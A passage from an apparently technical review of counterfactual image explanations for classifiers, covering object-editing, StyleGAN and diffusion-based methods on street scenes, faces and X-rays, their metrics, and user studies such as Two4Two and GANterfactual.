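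A list of objects also leaves out some ordinary concepts. The driving classifier that Jacob and colleagues examined responded to the colour of a traffic light. V-CECE can remove a traffic light but cannot turn it from red to green. If DenseNet's decision depends on the light being green, V-CECE will edit cars, poles and buildings without changing that decision, and the long sequence of edits will look like a failure by DenseNet to use human concepts.

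The results also show no clear divide between old and new models. With local ordering, EfficientNet reached 98.1% success with 3.76 edits, almost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (98.2% and 3.78). Turning on reasoning made Claude's sequences longer, although the underlying network was the same. If short sequences were a sign of shared concepts, reasoning would have to remove some of those concepts from the model. Spanos and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that reasoning in words can interfere with recognising images. If so, the number of edits depends on more than the concepts a model has.

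Spanos and colleagues also measured which edits were most important for each classifier. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common edits for changing "stop" to "move" were removing cars, poles, streetlights and people. Sonnet's top concept had an importance of 0.37, compared with 0.23 for DenseNet's, which they take as a sign that the older networks' decisions are partly random. But Claude 3 Haiku's top concept also scored 0.23, and Haiku had slightly more concepts with some importance than DenseNet (39 against 35). They criticise Haiku for linking roadside vegetation with "stop", but the poles and streetlights in Sonnet's edits don't usually stop a car either.

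Despite these objections, the example with the blocked road still shows that removing the car was not enough to change DenseNet's output from "stop" in that picture. An engineer would want to know this, but finding out why would take separate tests of the repainted patch, the traffic light and the remaining objects.

### Comparing two edits with twelve

Spanos and colleagues also tested V-CECE on everyday scenes from Visual Genome, where the labels are types of place. They report that it needs far fewer edits than earlier methods:

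| Method | ResNet18 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dervakos and colleagues | 12.15 | 12.83 | 12.81 |
| Dimitriou and colleagues | 12.18 | 12.88 | 12.84 |
| V-CECE | 2.53–2.56 | 2.06–2.74 | 2.68–2.96 |

The earlier methods list every difference in objects between the query image and a real image of the target class. V-CECE computes the same kind of list but stops working through it once the label changes. The table therefore compares complete lists with partial ones, so it doesn't show that V-CECE finds better edits. The same applies to V-CECE's reported reduction, from 121 to 12, in the number of edits with some importance for "bedroom" images.

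Stopping early is useful because it suggests that most edits on a full list are unnecessary. Earlier methods could not discover this because they never ran the classifier on an edited image. But the shortened list may not be the shortest possible. If the label changes after the third edit, that edit may have been enough by itself, and V-CECE does not try undoing the first two. By contrast, SEDC, which removes regions from a photograph, begins by trying each region separately.

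In the table, the label from ResNet18, a small, older convolutional network, changed after about 2.5 edits, slightly sooner than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its success rate was 96.4–98.4%. If older networks generally ignored the objects that people consider relevant, we would expect ResNet18 to need longer sequences too. The difference on the street photographs may therefore have more to do with DenseNet's training, or with how hard it is to paint a large car out of a street, than with the type of model.

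## Changing facial attributes with generative models

A smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so a program cannot add one by inserting an object. For portraits, researchers instead use a generative model to redraw the face until the classifier's prediction changes for an attribute such as "smiling" or "young". The redrawn faces often look like real photographs, but it is hard to tell which of the visible changes affected the prediction.

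### One style number at a time

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman et al., 2021) trains a generative model to explain a specific classifier. The method, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, which generates each face from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes one visible property, such as whether the person wears glasses.

An ordinary generator may leave out details that the classifier uses. When Lang and colleagues trained one on photographs of retinas without involving the classifier, it drew only healthy-looking retinas, so it could not show signs of disease. StylEx gives the generator the classifier's output as an extra input, and its training includes the penalty

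$$L_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[f(\hat{x}) \,\|\, f(x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\hat{x}$ the redrawn version and $f$ the classifier. $D_{KL}$ is zero when the classifier gives both pictures the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge.

After training, a search called AttFind looks for the coordinates that move the classifier's output. If the target class is "young", it works as follows:

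1. It takes faces that the classifier labels "old", moves each coordinate up and down in every face, and records how much the score for "young" changes.
2. It picks the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
3. It sets aside the faces for which that change alone raised the score past a threshold, and repeats the search on the rest.

For the age classifier, the top coordinate controlled glasses. Changing up to ten of the top coordinates flipped the age classifier's decision for 93.9% of 1,000 faces and a gender classifier's for 83.2%. Training without the classifier gave almost the same results for faces, 93.0% and 82.7%. Including the classifier mattered more for finer details, raising the share of decisions flipped from 58.2% to 91.2% for diseased leaves and from 0% to 100% for retinas.

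Lang and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the changes. Each participant saw four short animations. The two on the left showed the same coordinate changing, and the participant had to choose which of the two on the right showed it again. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Classifier | StylEx | Ordinary StyleGAN2 with an older way of choosing coordinates |
|---|---|---|
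| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% |

In a second test, other people described the most prominent change in one to four words. They all used the word "glasses" for the top age coordinate. The descriptions all had a word in common for every StylEx coordinate except one, compared with fewer than half of the older method's coordinates.

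These results show that people can recognise and name the changes, but the names may be incomplete. If a coordinate added glasses and slightly greyed the hair, everyone would still write "glasses". The participants also didn't have to predict the classifier's output.

A replication, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, tested 54 people using smaller, lower-quality images. Its results broadly supported the original claims, though people could identify the attributes only "to a certain degree". The more attributes a counterfactual changed, the less realistic it looked.

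### Adding noise and removing it again

Most newer methods use a diffusion model. To train one, researchers add random noise to photographs and teach a network to remove it in small steps. After $t$ steps of noise, the photograph $x$ has become

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. When it reaches 0.64, for example, each colour value is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise.

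The model starts from pure noise when it generates a new face, but from a partly noised copy when it edits an existing portrait. This copy preserves the pose and the broad shapes while the model redraws the details. At each step, the network estimates the average $\mu(z_t)$ and the spread $\Sigma(z_t)$ of the slightly cleaner images that could have produced $z_t$, and the program picks one at random.

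Without steering, this produces a face much like the original. Classifier guidance steers it towards the target class $y'$ by shifting the average at every step:

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla_{z_t} L(f(z_t), y'),\; \Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution and $L$ is again the loss. Subtracting the gradient of $L$ slightly raises the classifier's score for a smile in the next image. The denoising network keeps the result looking like a face.

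The problem with this formula is $f(z_t)$, the classifier's output for a noisy image. An ordinary classifier is trained only on clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy image is unreliable. The inventors of guidance trained a separate classifier on noisy images, but a counterfactual has to explain the original classifier.

### Giving the classifier a clean picture

In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) solved this problem with DiME, the first counterfactual method to use diffusion. At every step, DiME removes all the noise from a copy of the current image and runs the classifier on this clean copy, $x_t$. The loss also includes terms that keep the copy close to the original portrait.

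Tracing the loss back through all the denoising steps would take too much memory. DiME instead treats $z_t$ as if somebody had made it by adding noise to $x_t$ with the formula above, which gives a simple approximation:

$$\nabla_{z_t} L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}\, \nabla_{x_t} L$$

Jeanneret and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of steering on a small set of portraits:

| Where the steering comes from | Success rate |
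|---|---|
| No steering | 8.6% |
| Classifier run on the noisy image | 19.7% |
| Classifier run on the original portrait at every step | 70.0% |
| Classifier run on the clean copy (DiME) | 97.9% |

DiME is slow. It starts at noise level 60 and cleans a new copy at each level on the way down, so it runs the denoising network about 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 times for one picture.

A year later, the same team introduced ACE. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, change the portrait's pixels directly, as an adversarial attack does, but place the diffusion model between the portrait and the classifier:

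$$\min_{x'} \; L\big(f(F(x')),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

The filter $F$ adds a little noise and then removes it. This also removes the fine speckle that an ordinary attack depends on, so the optimiser has to make larger, smoother changes. Together, the filter and classifier behave like a robust classifier, although the classifier's weights stay the same.

The filter also changes features irrelevant to the decision, such as the hairstyle. ACE therefore uses a second stage to mark the area where the edited face differs most from the original and restore everything outside it.

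### Keeping the edit in one place

MaskDiME, from February 2026, marks the editable area again at every step, whereas ACE marks it only once, after the search. Guo and colleagues based MaskDiME on DiME but replaced the slow cleaning of each copy with a single estimate, made by subtracting the network's predicted noise from $z_t$. This crude estimate alone reduced the success rate for smiles to 55.2% and raised FID from DiME's 3.2 to 95.8. Multiplying the gradient by eight brought the success rate to 100%, but the edits then spread over the picture and FID was still 15.9.

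MaskDiME solves this problem with masks. At every step, it finds the 5% of pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest, or 10% when the attribute is age. Only these pixels and their immediate neighbours keep the steered update. The others come from the original portrait, with a matching amount of noise added. The masked area can move as the face changes. FID fell to 0.7 with the success rate still at 100%, and the method ran more than 30 times faster than DiME. A second, smaller mask controls which parts of the clean estimate the classifier receives, but using one mask for both purposes gave the same FID and success rate.

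Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, a paper from October, examine what happens when the steering conflicts with the generator. CLEAR works on a compressed code and uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity $v$, the direction in which the noisy code should move to become a natural image. The classifier supplies a push $u$ towards the target class. When $u$ points partly against $v$, CLEAR splits it into a part along the line of $v$ and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the first:

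$$\hat{u} = u_{\perp} + (1-\beta)\, u_{\parallel} \qquad\qquad \beta = \text{clip}\left(\frac{-\cos(u, v)}{0.5},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

CLEAR removes 20% of the opposing part if the cosine is −0.1, for example, and all of it if the cosine is −0.5 or below. On average, it kept 83–89% of the opposing part. Keeping all of it raised FID for smiles from 2.2 to 4.5 and changed more attributes other than the smile. Removing all of it lowered the success rate from 99.6% to 95.6%.

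CLEAR also limits the edit to a region. It computes a heatmap for the target class, keeps the strongest 5% of pixels for smiles or 12% for age, and enlarges the biggest connected patch among them. It updates the patch at every step. At the end, it copies the pixels outside the patch from the original portrait, because decoding the compressed code would otherwise alter them slightly.

Zeng and colleagues compared the methods on CelebA-HQ. In the table below, the first number is for smiles and the second for age. A separate network counted how many facial attributes changed.

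| Method | Success rate | FID | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% / 97.0% | 18.1 / 18.7 | 2.6 / 2.1 |
| ACE | At least 95% | 3.2 / 5.3 | 1.6 / 1.5 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% / 99.6% | 2.5 / 4.4 | 1.4 / 1.8 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% / 100% | 2.2 / 4.1 | 1.3 / 1.4 |

CLEAR was also 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME. These results show better picture quality, speed and precision, but they are weaker evidence of faithfulness. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the background stays unchanged because CLEAR copies it, so an unchanged background doesn't show that the patch is in the right place.

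A single patch can also leave out features that the classifier uses. For example, if an age classifier relies on both grey hair and wrinkles around the mouth, CLEAR's final picture can show changes in both places only if one connected patch covers them.

### Switching named concepts on and off

MaskDiME and CLEAR show where the face changed but leave the reader to name the change. C-VCE, which Oueslati and colleagues published in July 2026, lets the user choose a named concept to change. Its denoising network has a layer of labelled concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", in the middle. The first half of the network estimates how strongly each concept is present in the noisy image, and the second half uses these estimates to predict the noise. The user can overwrite an estimate, for example by changing "smiling" from 0 to 1.

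To strengthen the effect, C-VCE predicts the noise twice, once with the user's concepts $c'$ and once with the network's own estimates $c$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z_t, c') - w\,\epsilon(z_t, c)$$

The main results use $w = 3$, which gives the difference a weight of four. A gradient-based mask again limits the edit to part of the image, and a second term pulls the rest back towards the original.

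Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with L-DVCE, an older diffusion method that also works on compressed images. For smiles, C-VCE had a slightly lower success rate (97.9% against 99.8%), but its pixel changes were 31% smaller. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's pictures, compared with 3.8% of L-DVCE's.

However, C-VCE explains the concept predictor inside its own generator, not a classifier that is already deployed. A separate classifier helps place the mask and check whether the edit worked, but it doesn't determine what the network draws. The success rate therefore shows that C-VCE can draw a smile that another classifier recognises, but not which parts of the smile that classifier uses. An engineer could still use C-VCE to make test pictures for a deployed classifier, as long as they treated each result as an experiment.

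### Attributes that occur together

Oueslati and colleagues also used both methods to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. L-DVCE succeeded in 74.8% of cases, often with visible flaws. C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% and left the face mostly unchanged in the rest. When they used C-VCE to change a woman's face to male, it removed her make-up but kept her long hair, because CelebA includes men with long hair.

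They regard this as respecting the natural correlations between attributes. It keeps the pictures plausible, but it is a drawback for explanation. If a gender classifier changed its prediction whenever a beard appeared, a picture of a woman with a beard added would be a useful test, but C-VCE would rarely produce one.

The same correlations can add things that the classifier doesn't use, as may have happened with the lipstick in Goldwasser and Hooker's counterfactuals. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a causal model of facial attributes in which making a person old raises the probability of grey hair, glasses, wrinkles and bags under the eyes. A counterfactual from such a model shows how the classifier would respond if the person were old, with everything that usually accompanies age, but it doesn't show whether the glasses mattered. StylEx gives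 better evidence about this because it changes one coordinate at a time and measures the effect on the classifier, although a coordinate may combine several changes.

The count of changed attributes seems to reward methods that avoid such extras. Jeanneret and colleagues object, in the DiME paper, that a low count can also mean that the method missed something. If a smile classifier really uses several correlated attributes, an explainer that reveals all of them will score worse than one that changes only the mouth. They propose a different measure, the Correlation Difference:

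$$CD = \sum_a \big| c_{qa} - c^{M}_{qa} \big|$$

Here $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the target attribute $q$ and another attribute $a$ in the dataset's labels, and $c^{M}_{qa}$ is the correlation between their changes in the counterfactuals. Lower values are supposed to be better. DiME scored 2.30 and the older method DiVE scored 2.36. The gap was much larger in the number of attributes changed, which was 3.72 for DiME and 4.63 for DiVE.

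But the Correlation Difference doesn't measure faithfulness either, because it compares the edits with the dataset and not with the classifier. If a smile classifier ignored make-up, the correct explanation would leave make-up unchanged. This would count as an error under the measure whenever smiles and make-up were correlated in the labels.

A more direct solution is to make a separate picture for each attribute. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing only one concept per counterfactual where possible. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, do this with an existing image model that turns the portrait into a list of numbers $z$. They break this list down into separate directions, ideally one for each attribute, and fit a weighted sum $w \cdot z$ that imitates the classifier.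 For each direction $v_k$, they then move the portrait just far enough to reverse the sign of the score:

$$\delta = \frac{-2\, w \cdot z}{w \cdot v_k}\; v_k$$

Suppose the score is 3, and one unit of "blond hair" raises it by 2 while one unit of "make-up" raises it by 0.5. Reversing the score to −3 takes a change of 3 units in blond hair or 12 in make-up. The smaller the change needed, the more the attribute matters, at least to the model that imitates the classifier. A diffusion model generates the resulting portraits, which can then be tested on the original classifier.

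Using directions to separate attributes is promising, provided the directions really are separate. When the attributes are unlabelled, Bender and Morik use the directions along which the image data vary most, but they note that these need not correspond to concepts people would recognise.

### What the generator adds by itself

Even if all attributes were independent in the data, the picture could mislead because the generator is good at drawing faces. Suppose a smile classifier responds only to raised cheeks. The steering raises the cheeks, and because the generator was trained on real faces, it also opens the mouth and shows teeth. The classifier's output changes, the picture looks natural, and the reader wrongly concludes that the classifier detects teeth.

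Results from DiME and ACE suggest that this risk is real. DiME's unsteered version, which added and removed noise without using the classifier, still changed the classifier's output for 8.6% of the portraits. For ACE, Jeanneret and colleagues passed finished edits through the diffusion model again, also without using the classifier. The number of changed attributes barely changed (from 3.48 to 3.43), but the Correlation Difference fell from 3.05 to 1.68. They take this as evidence that the generative model captures how attributes depend on one another. Some of the correlated changes in the final picture may therefore come from the generator rather than the classifier.

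A second classifier can influence the edits in a similar way. Luu and colleagues explain that DVCE, the method L-DVCE derives from, uses a separate robust classifier to make its edits meaningful. When the gradients of the two classifiers point in very different directions, DVCE mainly follows the robust one. The edit may then show features that the robust classifier uses but the classifier being explained does not.

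One way to check an edit is to make the same change without a generator. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many of ACE's edits from "young" to "old" included a frown. When they photographed a person first without a frown and then with one, in the same surroundings, the classifier's answer changed from young to old. Other edits suggested that a smile classifier responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks. It did label an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. One or two demonstrations per test can't show how common these errors are, but they are better evidence than generated pictures, however realistic, that the smile classifier responds to more than the smile itself.

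### What an explainer should achieve

In their 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues argue that an explainer should satisfy three requirements, which they take from a 1993 paper on expert systems:

- Fidelity: the edit should follow a main tendency of the classifier, not an accident near one image.
- Understandability: the edit should change few nameable things, and change them clearly.
- Sufficiency: the explainer should offer several different counterfactuals when the classifier uses several features.

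They measure fidelity with the test described earlier, which checks whether an edit also flips the prediction of an imitation of the classifier. For understandability, they compare the largest attribute change with the average of the others. If one attribute changes by 1 and the rest by 0.1 each, the score is 0.9. For sufficiency, they measure how much two counterfactuals of the same portrait differ in the attributes they change.

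The 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues defines fidelity more strictly. A faithful counterfactual must be realistic, slightly different versions of it must receive the same new label, and the change must point in the direction in which the classifier's score changes most. The last condition would detect added glasses that don't affect the classifier. If an edit adds 3 units of grey hair and 4 units of glasses, but the classifier responds only to grey hair, the cosine between the edit and that direction is 0.6, when it should be close to 1. Nobody can calculate this cosine directly for real images. The imitation test is a poor substitute, since a second classifier that also ignored glasses would still change its label because of the grey hair.

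The 2025 paper introduces the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which is designed to meet all three requirements. SCE guides its changes to the image with a smoothed imitation of the classifier, which has fewer local irregularities to exploit. It undoes unnecessary changes at every step and prevents a second counterfactual from repeating the changes in the first. For a classifier of blond hair, one counterfactual changed the hair colour and another altered features associated with gender, which exposed a spurious correlation that a single counterfactual might not have revealed.

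To create a test with a known answer, Bender and colleagues added a small copyright tag to CelebA portraits so that it correlated with smiling, and trained a classifier on them. In place of a user, a program given the right answers examined the counterfactuals and proposed corrected training data, and the researchers retrained the classifier. The last column below shows the share of the classifier's errors that retraining removed on test portraits without the misleading correlation. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME.

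| Method | Success rate | Successful edits that also flip the imitation | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 69.6% |

DiME changed the classifier's predictions far more often than ACE did, but its images were almost useless for correcting the classifier. This is strong evidence against judging explainers by how often they change predictions.

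The comparison with SCE is less clear-cut. SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and the fidelity test uses another, so the test may favour SCE. On smile portraits without a tag, ACE had a higher success rate (99% against 81%) and higher fidelity (98.0% against 92.6%). The share of errors removed is a fairer measure because it depends on whether the pictures help repair the classifier. SCE also led on this measure with a vision transformer, though by a smaller margin (30.9% against 16.0% for ACE).

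Bender and colleagues liken this procedure to a reproducible user study. They prefer it to asking people's opinions, since people may favour explanations that match their expectations. This concern about ratings is reasonable, but the simulated user already knows which feature is spurious. A real user would first have to notice the tag in the corner and realise that it mattered.

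## Testing whether counterfactual images teach people what a classifier uses

Two experiments tested counterfactual images on people rather than a simulated user, and reached different conclusions. In one, people learned about as much from a plain grid of example images as from counterfactuals. In the other, people shown counterfactuals predicted a classifier's output far better than people shown heatmaps. The conclusions probably differ partly because the experiments compared counterfactuals with different alternatives, though their images and tasks also differed.

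### Two animals made of blocks

It is hard to check people's answers about what a classifier relies on when the images are real photographs. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using computer-generated pictures. Its program, Two4Two, draws two invented animals, a Peeky and a Stretchy. Each has a spine of four blocks and four more blocks as legs. One pair of legs is always extended, and the other pair sits further in on a Peeky than on a Stretchy.

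The program also controls the animal's colour (from red to blue), the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres), its posture and the colour of the background. An experimenter can turn a red background blue without changing anything else.

Leg position is a number from 0 to 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48 upwards, so between 0.48 and 0.52 the legs don't reveal which animal it is. Sixt and colleagues created this overlap to give a classifier a reason to use other clues, and they planted two:

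- Colour helps with the ambiguous animals. In the overlap, Stretchies are more likely to be red and Peekies blue. Away from the overlap, colour gradually becomes random.
- Block shape goes along with the type of animal but adds no information. Clear Peekies consist mostly of cubes and clear Stretchies mostly of rounder blocks, but in the overlap the shape is random.

Background and posture are random throughout.

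A network may not use a planted clue, so Sixt and colleagues trained a classifier and compared its outputs within pairs of images that differed in only one attribute.

| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
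| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

R² is the share of the variation in the score changes that a straight line explains. It is high for colour because making an animal redder tends to push the score towards Stretchy, but zero for bending because the same bend may push the score either way.

On this basis, the experiment counted it as correct to call leg position, colour and shape relevant to the classifier, and background and posture irrelevant. That division is less obvious in the first two columns, where bending the body flipped almost as many predictions as changing the block shape and moved the score slightly more. Someone who called posture relevant would have been right that it sometimes changes the output, but wrong about the direction of its effect.

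### Running the classifier backwards

Most of the methods described so far need a separate generative model to draw the changed picture, and that model can add changes of its own. Sixt and colleagues used an invertible neural network, which can do both jobs. Each of its layers is a calculation that one can undo exactly. Run forwards, the network $\varphi$ turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, and a weighted sum of these numbers gives the score:

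$$z = \varphi(x) \qquad\qquad f(x) = w \cdot z + b$$

Run backwards, it turns any such list into an image. To make a counterfactual, one adds a multiple of the weights to the list and runs the network in reverse:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

The new score is $f(x) + \alpha\,(w \cdot w)$, so we can calculate the right $\alpha$ without searching for it. Suppose the list has only two numbers, the weights are (3, 4) and the score is −5. Since $w \cdot w$ is 25, an $\alpha$ of 0.4 raises the score by 10, to +5, and changes the list by (1.2, 1.6). No change with a smaller L2 distance would raise the score as much.

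This avoids two difficulties of other methods. The network reconstructs the original image exactly, whereas OCTET's redrawn streets differ from the photographs before the search begins. The direction $w$ also comes from the classifier itself, whereas Bender and Morik take theirs from a model that imitates it.

But the step along $w$ changes every number in the list that has nonzero weight, as searches with a squared distance tend to do, so the resulting picture may contain many faint changes alongside the important ones. The method also works only for classifiers built to be invertible. The classifier in this experiment had 687 layers and 261 million parameters, and was 96.7% accurate on a task that people learn within minutes. Sixt and colleagues trained it both to classify the animals and to model what the images look like, because otherwise inverting it might not have produced realistic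 pictures.

### Three ways of showing 50 images

The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to three groups of 80. All of them saw 50 images in ten rows of five:

- The counterfactual group saw one animal per row, changed step by step from a confident "Peeky" to a confident "Stretchy". The unchanged originals were not shown.
- The concept group saw images with highlighted regions. A program had found patterns in the network's internal activations, and the researchers kept the five that correlated best with the score. Unlike the concepts of Abid and colleagues, these patterns had no names.
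- The baseline group saw 50 ordinary images in columns sorted by the classifier's score. The labels ran from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other.

The sorted grid requires only the classifier's outputs. Sixt and colleagues included it because an engineer without an explanation method could still look at examples, and an explanation should improve on that.

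Participants had to hold an academic degree, watch three training videos and pass comprehension tests. They then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the classifier, gave a written reason, and earned a bonus of £0.40 for each correct answer. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and main statistical tests in advance. They expected counterfactuals to do better than the grid and concepts to do worse.

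They had also checked that the grid left room for improvement. In a preliminary study with 43 valid participants, 86% recognised from the grid that leg position mattered, but only 49% recognised that colour did. An earlier paper on the dataset, *Two4Two* (2021), reported a similar result with different planted clues. Of 30 people, 43% noticed that colour mattered and 47% noticed that rotation did.

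### Counterfactuals against the sorted grid

Sixt and colleagues excluded people whose written answers showed that they had seriously misunderstood the task, which left 192 participants. The table shows how many judged each attribute correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Sorted grid (71) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
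| Colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

The difference of 3.7 points between counterfactuals and the grid was not significant (p = 0.441), but this doesn't prove the two are equally good. If individual scores varied by about 20 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 3 points in favour of the grid to 11 in favour of counterfactuals. That would still rule out the large advantage one might expect from a method that needs a specially built network.

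The effect of the counterfactuals also differed between attributes, which the average does not show. It is easy to guess that a classifier of these animals looks at the legs, but colour was harder to find. Of the 62 people with counterfactuals, 51 found it, compared with 42 of the 71 people with the grid. However, 13 people with counterfactuals wrongly thought the background mattered, compared with three with the grid. This trade-off may suit an engineer looking for spurious correlations, because a false suspicion is easy to check by changing the background and running the classifier again, while a missed clue may stay hidden. The evidence for these differences is somewhat weaker than for the main result because Sixt and colleagues had not planned the comparisons of single attributes in advance, though they corrected the p-values for multiple tests (below 0.001 for legs, and 0.033 for both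 colour and background).

The exclusions may also have favoured counterfactuals. The researchers removed 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals for misunderstandings or careless answers, but only nine of the 80 who saw the grid. Chance could explain the gap, but if counterfactuals are harder to understand, removing the people they confused makes them look better than they would be in use.

Participants who were shown concepts did much worse than guessing. They expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. Like a heatmap, the highlighting also couldn't separate colour from block shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

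The written answers suggest another reason why people missed the colour clue, whichever images they saw. Many reasoned that if colour mattered, every Peeky would be blue, so they dismissed colour after seeing a single red one. People who thought in probabilities did better. One participant who saw counterfactuals wrote that Peeky was "more likely to be blue", though not always. Better images might not help people who expect a classifier to follow strict rules.

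### Faint changes that misled people

The background changed slightly in the counterfactuals. Of the people who saw them, 29 wrote that they noticed no change and 21 wrote that they noticed one. Twelve of those 21 concluded that the background was relevant, and the other nine thought the change was too small to matter.

To measure the changes, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the attributes from an image. Between the two ends of a row, leg position changed by 0.66 on average, block shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and background by 0.045. The first three attributes run from 0 to 1, and the background has nearly the same range. The background therefore changed by only about 5% of its range, but this was enough to mislead one in five people.

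They take these figures as support for the method, since the relevant attributes changed most. But block shape changed more in the pictures than colour did, even though colour affected the classifier more. One possible reason is that the network had also learned what typical animals look like, and typical Stretchies have rounder blocks. Whatever the cause, a reader can't infer how much an attribute affects the classifier from how much it changes in the pictures.

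The background errors are a reason to confine edits to one object. MaskDiME and CLEAR copy most of the picture from the original, and OCTET can keep every blob but one fixed, so these methods should make fewer irrelevant changes. If all 13 people had judged the background correctly, the average for counterfactuals would have risen from 84.5% to 88.7%. However, Sixt and colleagues did not test such a method, and people might have made other mistakes with one.

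Some of the errors would also remain if the edit were confined to the animal. Colour, block shape, leg position and posture all belong to the same object, and 29% of the people with counterfactuals were wrong about posture. Separating these attributes would require a method that can change each one by itself. An edit confined to the animal, like the swaps confined to the bird, also could not reveal that a classifier uses the background. A safer design would make one picture in which only the animal may change and another in which only the background may change, then report which of them altered the output.

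### Turning clear lungs cloudy

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested counterfactuals for a classifier that labelled chest X-rays as showing healthy lungs or pneumonia. It classified 91.7% of the test images correctly. They deliberately left it imperfect because an explanation should also help people understand a classifier's mistakes.

Their method builds on CycleGAN, a pair of generative models that translate images between two collections. One generator, $G$, makes a healthy X-ray look like pneumonia, and the other, $F$, does the reverse. Each is trained against a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. Training also checks that translating an image there and back returns the original, so it doesn't require X-rays of the same patient in both conditions.

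An ordinary CycleGAN learns what distinguishes the two collections, which need not be what the classifier uses. Mertes and colleagues therefore added the classifier $C$ to the training:

$$L_{counter} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left\lVert C(G(x)) - \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} \right\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\left\lVert C(F(y)) - \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \right\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is a healthy X-ray, $y$ is one with pneumonia, and $C$ gives the probabilities of "healthy" and "pneumonia", in that order. If the classifier assigns $G$'s picture a 30% probability of "healthy" and 70% of "pneumonia", the penalty is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$. The penalty is zero only when the probability of "pneumonia" is 100%.

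With this term, 94.7% of the pictures changed the classifier's output, compared with 37.8% for an ordinary CycleGAN trained on the same two collections. Most of the ordinary CycleGAN's pictures would therefore have been useless as counterfactuals. With the term, adding signs of pneumonia changed the output 99.8% of the time, and removing them changed it 87.2% of the time.

The penalty also makes the changes large, because it still applies after the label has flipped. Mertes and colleagues wanted large changes for people without medical training, but expect experts might find the pictures exaggerated. A target such as 49% and 51% would keep the changes smaller, though they did not test it thoroughly.

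### Predicting with the explanation in view

Mertes and colleagues recruited people online for the user study and analysed the answers of 118, only eight of whom had experience in healthcare. Each participant saw one kind of explanation: counterfactuals, LIME or Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network and gives each pixel a relevance score. Participants could use a slider to fade from the X-ray to the counterfactual or heatmap.

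Participants then gave their own diagnosis for each of 12 X-rays, predicted the classifier's diagnosis, and learned what it was. The classifier was wrong about six of the 12, so medical knowledge alone would not have been enough to predict its diagnoses.

The table gives the advantage of counterfactuals as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

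| Outcome | Advantage over LRP | Advantage over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's output | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the classifier uses | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | Not significant |

If prediction scores follow a normal distribution, an effect size of d = 1.5 means that the average person shown counterfactuals did better than about 93% of the people shown heatmaps.

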